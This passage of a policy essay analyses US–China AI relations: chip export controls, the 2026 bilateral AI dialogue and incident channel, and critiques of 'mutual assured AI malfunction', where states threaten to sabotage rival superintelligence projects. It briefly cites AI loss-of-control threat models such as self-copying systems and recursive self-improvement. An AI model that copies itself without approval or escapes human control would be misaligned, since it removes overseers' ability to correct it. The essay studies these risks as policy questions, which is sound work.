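- In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's most celebrated computer scientist, joined Western colleagues in Beijing to call for "red lines", such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human approval.
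- In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. A second version a year later gave more attention to the loss of human control.
- In December 2024, the month Washington listed 136 more Chinese firms, 17 Chinese companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei signed voluntary safety commitments.

Support for restraint therefore grew alongside techno-nationalism. That counts against the simplest version of the claim that pressure silences moderates, but it doesn't show that the controls helped them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first countrywide controls, and concern about AI rose in many countries. Chinese advocates of restraint might have gained more support without the controls.

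The restraint was also limited to testing models, labelling their output and keeping humans in charge. This suits the Communist Party, which wants to control information anyway. None of the government frameworks capped the size of models or the computing power used to train them. Scientists could advocate testing without opposing Chinese chips, so techno-nationalists had little reason to attack them. A foreign demand that China stop a particular AI project would put the same scientists in a much harder position.

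The chip controls may have harmed the case for safety in two less visible ways. They make American talk of AI risk look like an excuse for keeping others behind. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan, a founding member of an AI cooperation body that China launched in July 2026, warned the UN Security Council that September against using safety for "denial of technology". The controls also made open models, which anyone can download and change, more valuable to China as a way to depend less on American software. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, but Beijing would now give up more by limiting releases.

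### The AI dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second round under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. After Xi visited the White House, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. They are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

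Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied. Xi nevertheless greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on 18 November, an honour he had never given a foreign leader.

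After the two presidents met, Bessent said they had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action. China said, more vaguely, that the two countries should keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check compliance or what counts as a major action. None of these accounts describes officials comparing tests.

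The new chip rule did not stop the dialogue, which has nonetheless produced little that would bind either side. Beijing also had a reason to stay friendly that was unrelated to AI safety. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that China sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. If so, Chinese leaders were trying to help a relative moderate in the rival state, as Putnam would expect.

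Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing saw Trump's officials fighting among themselves and didn't know whom to talk to.

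## Threats to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to stop any state from dominating the others through superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. MAIM would come with a demand and a threat of destruction, unlike the American chip controls. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplied data for training models, when the paper came out.

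### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and his co-authors think a government would have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control could invent weapons nobody else could counter, and if it lost control, the AI itself could endanger every country. They expect governments to sabotage such a project rather than wait for it to succeed, and the threat of sabotage to discourage states from attempting one.

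The sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical damage to data centres. An escalation ladder would order these measures by severity, so that a government could start with a mild one and show that it was prepared to go further. The government would also tell its rival what kind of project would provoke a response. The main example of such a project is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next.

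A government that can't see inside a rival's data centres might attack one that only runs a consumer chatbot, or miss one that matters. The proposal therefore includes talks about thresholds, checks on where advanced chips are, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The standoff is meant to last some years, until states can agree on limits they can verify.

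Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that no government will halt its AI research based only on a rival's promise, or rush to admit inspectors without a strong reason. In their view, fear of sabotage would give governments that reason, and the ability to sabotage would enforce any agreement they reached.

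They treat the threatened state as a single decision-maker and discuss domestic politics only in the state making the threat. They expect that state's leaders to have little trouble justifying sabotage once people recognize the danger. If the threatened state protects its project and refuses inspections, they would take that as confirmation of its "belligerent intentions".

Inferring from a buried data centre that a government is seeking dominance is risky, because a government frightened by a threat would protect its project too. Suppose 20 of 100 governments are seeking dominance. Without any threat, 8 of those 20 bury their data centres, and so do 4 of the other 80, so two thirds of the governments with buried data centres are seeking dominance. Under an open threat, 18 of the 20 bury them, and so do 56 of the other 80. Now only 24 per cent of the governments with buried data centres are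 seeking dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They wrote this three months after the strikes of June 2025, which stopped enrichment for a time but ended inspections. The case therefore supports the claim that sabotage can delay a programme, but not the claim that it leads to transparency. Iran also had no way to sabotage the American nuclear programme, so its leaders faced a one-sided demand.

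### What the critics object to

Most published objections to MAIM concern credibility or detection. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates the case he made in an earlier essay with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. The three find the threat hard to believe because, they argue, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, and they fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

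Another objection from that essay, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged. If the project is worth 10, giving it up makes v equal to −10 in the inequality v + p·c ≥ s. If sabotage would destroy only the project, c is 10. Unless sabotage is certain, v + p·c is then negative, so the target should refuse even if it would lose no prestige by yielding. The threat can work only if sabotage would destroy more than the target has to give up. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this point when they reply that MAIM could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods even if the rival kept racing.

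Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists conditions that made nuclear deterrence stable and finds most of them missing or doubtful for AI. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and a rival may not know which advance should trigger sabotage. China might also be afraid to attack, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

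AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on the difficulty of detecting a rival's AI progress. Counting chips and data centres can miss gains from better algorithms, as happened when the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. The essay also warns that both sides would have strong incentives for "extreme secrecy".

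Only two of these critics, Wildeford and Delaney, directly discuss hardliners. They write in a short passage that Americans might portray negotiating under a Chinese threat as "weak, dove-ish, and giving in to blackmail", which could prevent a settlement the country ought to accept. They add that anti-war feeling could push the other way. Delaney is more explicit in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, where he thinks a sense of weakness could let "militarists and China hawks" win the argument, but that a government could avoid this by saying it had slowed down because of its own safety worries.

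Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. If backlash cut the chance of backing down to 40 per cent, the overall chance would fall to about 17 per cent.

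Delaney treats China as a single actor, which he considers somewhat accurate, so the hawks he discusses are all American. The critics he reviews work at RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he cites no Chinese reply to MAIM. Nobody in this debate has worked out which Chinese officials would gain from an American threat.

Mazarr proposed in 2026 that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, instead of threatening sabotage. He would combine this with better intelligence, continued investment and protection against attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would give one country total dominance. A summary of his proposal written by ChatGPT, which he endorsed, warns that threats could encourage "secrecy, arms racing, and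 crisis instability". This warning is about the AI project itself and doesn't mention factions.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over limits on the pace of research. Under either plan, a moderate in Beijing wouldn't have to defend giving in to a threat, but he couldn't point to an American limit either, since both plans let American research continue. Mazarr would also hide and disperse American AI facilities, which a Chinese hardliner could cite as proof of a secret project.

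### The backlash argument in steps

1. A government announces that it will sabotage its rival's superintelligence project. MAIM calls for signals of this kind, though neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly adopted the policy.
2. In the threatened state, advocates of limits lose influence because their proposals now look like submission. The evidence is mixed. Iranian hardliners accused the negotiators of 2026 of staging a coup, but Chinese advocates of AI safety became more prominent while the chip controls tightened.
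3. The government protects the project and hides it better. This step has the strongest evidence, from Iran's plans to build under a mountain and Iraq's secret programme after the raid on Osirak.
4. Leaders commit themselves in public to keeping the project, which makes a later compromise harder. Iran's leaders did this with enrichment over two decades. China's commitment to technological self-reliance is similar, though it doesn't require superintelligence.

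The claim that threats strengthen hardliners depends on moderates losing influence, which is the weakest step in the argument. In Iran, the threats coincided with war and killings, and the chip controls came with no demand that Chinese scientists could be accused of obeying.

Threats of sabotage could lead a state to hide its AI projects without changing who holds influence there, since even an official who wants limits on AI has good reason to protect a data centre. Hidden programmes in Iran and Iraq are therefore good evidence that attacks make projects harder to see, but poor evidence that attacks discredit moderates. If hiding is the main danger, keeping the threat private would not remove it, because the officials who receive the threat are the ones who would order projects moved underground.

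In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project. A government can protect the project, threaten retaliation, or reassure and reward the potential attacker. A threatened cabinet would probably argue over these options. Hardliners could support protection and retaliation without giving anything up, while moderates would have to defend transparency towards the country that had just made the threat.

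No published study appears to have tested how sabotage threats affect moderates. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the AI race, players usually form four teams that represent governments and companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that governments sometimes attack when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. That supports the expectation that rivals would consider force, but it doesn't measure how a threat affects the factions within a team.

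In a RAND exercise, participants advised the American president after a cyberattack that turned out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. This tested their response to an accident rather than to a rival's ultimatum. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory. In its simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. The later models suggest that shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, could make cooperation possible. All the models treat each country as a single player, so they can't show whether threats weaken its moderates.

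A survey experiment could cheaply test the missing step, which is whether threats of sabotage make officials trust colleagues who support limits on AI less. Researchers could describe the same proposed limit to officials in both countries, tell half of them that the rival had threatened sabotage, and ask everyone how much they trusted a colleague who supported the limit.

### Beijing and Washington

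An American threat could change Chinese policy by persuading people who don't yet believe in superintelligence, and so help start the race it was meant to prevent. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr writes that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If Washington announced that it would risk war to stop a Chinese project, sceptical officials might conclude that the project was worth far more than they had thought. Chinese survey respondents seem to have reasoned this way about American threats over the exchange rate.

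China's leaders could censor news of the threat, but they would still know about it themselves. Scientists who meet American colleagues would face the most suspicion.

A Chinese threat could similarly harm Americans who want a slowdown, because they already face the charge that it would help China. NIPP, an American defence think tank, argues that China is behind in the most advanced models and hardware, so it gains from slowing others down while it tries to speed up. An open threat from Beijing would make that argument easier to believe. Anyone who defended the September 2026 AI dialogue by citing the risk of losing control of AI would have to explain why China wanted a slowdown badly enough to threaten sabotage.

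Advocates of a slowdown also have some political advantages in the United States that their counterparts in China lack. Delaney thinks the public cares little about dominating the world through AI and a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. In the survey experiment on Russian nuclear threats, fear of war made Britons more willing to give way. Congress could still accept a limit on one kind of research and pay to protect everything else. A president with a hawkish reputation would find the limit easier to defend than a dovish one would.

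### Replies to the backlash argument

Defenders of MAIM can answer that the threat is mutual. If both countries must stop at the same point, a moderate can describe the limit as a bargain between equals. But the limit would restrain the leading country more, because that country would reach it first and have more to give up. With the United States ahead, the threat would mostly restrain Americans, and American hawks would point this out.

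The demand could also be narrow. An intelligence recursion is only one kind of AI research, so a government could stop it and keep its chips, companies and other models. This should make yielding less humiliating. It is also the best answer to the claim that halting would harm a state as much as sabotage, since an attack on a data centre would destroy ordinary work too. But Delaney calls the boundary "fuzzy and continuous", because companies can hand over research to AI a little at a time. A rival would need close access to check that the research had stopped. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that monitoring AI would mean looking into a state's military and economic secrets, which hardliners would oppose even without a threat.

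A third defence of threats is that they give moderates an argument they need, as pressure did for Libya's reformers and Rouhani. Moderates may have a better argument on AI than they did on nuclear programmes, because losing control of a superintelligence would hurt the country that built it. A Chinese scientist can support limits on AI for that reason without mentioning Washington. A public American threat would make it harder for him to convince colleagues that this was his real reason.

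Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that spies and military hackers will prepare to disrupt rival AI projects anyway, since that is their job. They are probably right, but secret preparations don't force any minister to yield in public, so this argument supports having the ability to sabotage more than announcing it. The argument for an announcement is that a rival who doesn't know the limits may cross them by accident and suffer an attack that nobody wanted.

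### Four ways to make the threat

| Design | Value of complying (v) | Harm averted | Loss from yielding (s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public and general | −8 | 5 | 3 | −6 |
| Public and narrow | −4 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Private and narrow | −4 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Public and narrow, with an offer and assurances | −1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

These numbers are invented to show how the designs differ. Sabotage would do 10 units of harm, the offer is worth 3 units, and the target complies if its score is zero or more. The target thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to carry out a public threat and 40 per cent likely to carry out a private one. In the first three designs, it also sees a 10 per cent chance of sabotage even if it complies. The assurances in the last design reduce that chance to zero in the target's estimate.

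A general threat against "superintelligence" or "dominance" covers the most activity, but the target can't tell where the limit lies. It therefore has to give up more to be safe, and its hardliners can say that the rival wants to stop the whole national AI effort. Hendrycks and Khoja defend some ambiguity, noting that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. But ambiguity is less useful when moderates have to explain to colleagues what they would be giving up.

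A narrow public threat keeps most of the deterrence and requires a smaller concession. If yielding caused no loss of prestige, the threat would score 1 in the example and succeed. Whether MAIM works without an offer can therefore depend entirely on the political loss from yielding, which the MAIM proposal leaves out.

A private threat produces less backlash but is easier to doubt. If the target believed it as much as a public one, its score would rise to zero and it would barely succeed. South Korea and Taiwan yielded to private threats, but both depended on American protection. In the United States, companies make many of the main decisions about AI, so a secret message to the White House would not deter them unless the government acted on it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the key people already believe in it, and a private threat would reach few of them.

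A public threat paired with an offer and assurances still deters, and it gives moderates something to show at home. Libya's disarmament and the 2013 talks with Iran both followed this pattern. The United States could offer to halt the same research itself or to ease access to chips. However, hardliners in the threatening state may call the offer a reward for a rival's misbehaviour.

The assurances would be hard to make believable. Delaney doubts that the United States could make a promise now that would bind it once it had overwhelming superiority, because nobody could then punish it for breaking its word. He suggests that developers could instruct AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block attempts to build systems without that rule, though he thinks Washington may refuse to accept so strict a limit. A mutual halt that each side can check requires less trust, because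 a moderate can show his colleagues current inspection results instead of a promise about what the winner of the race would do.
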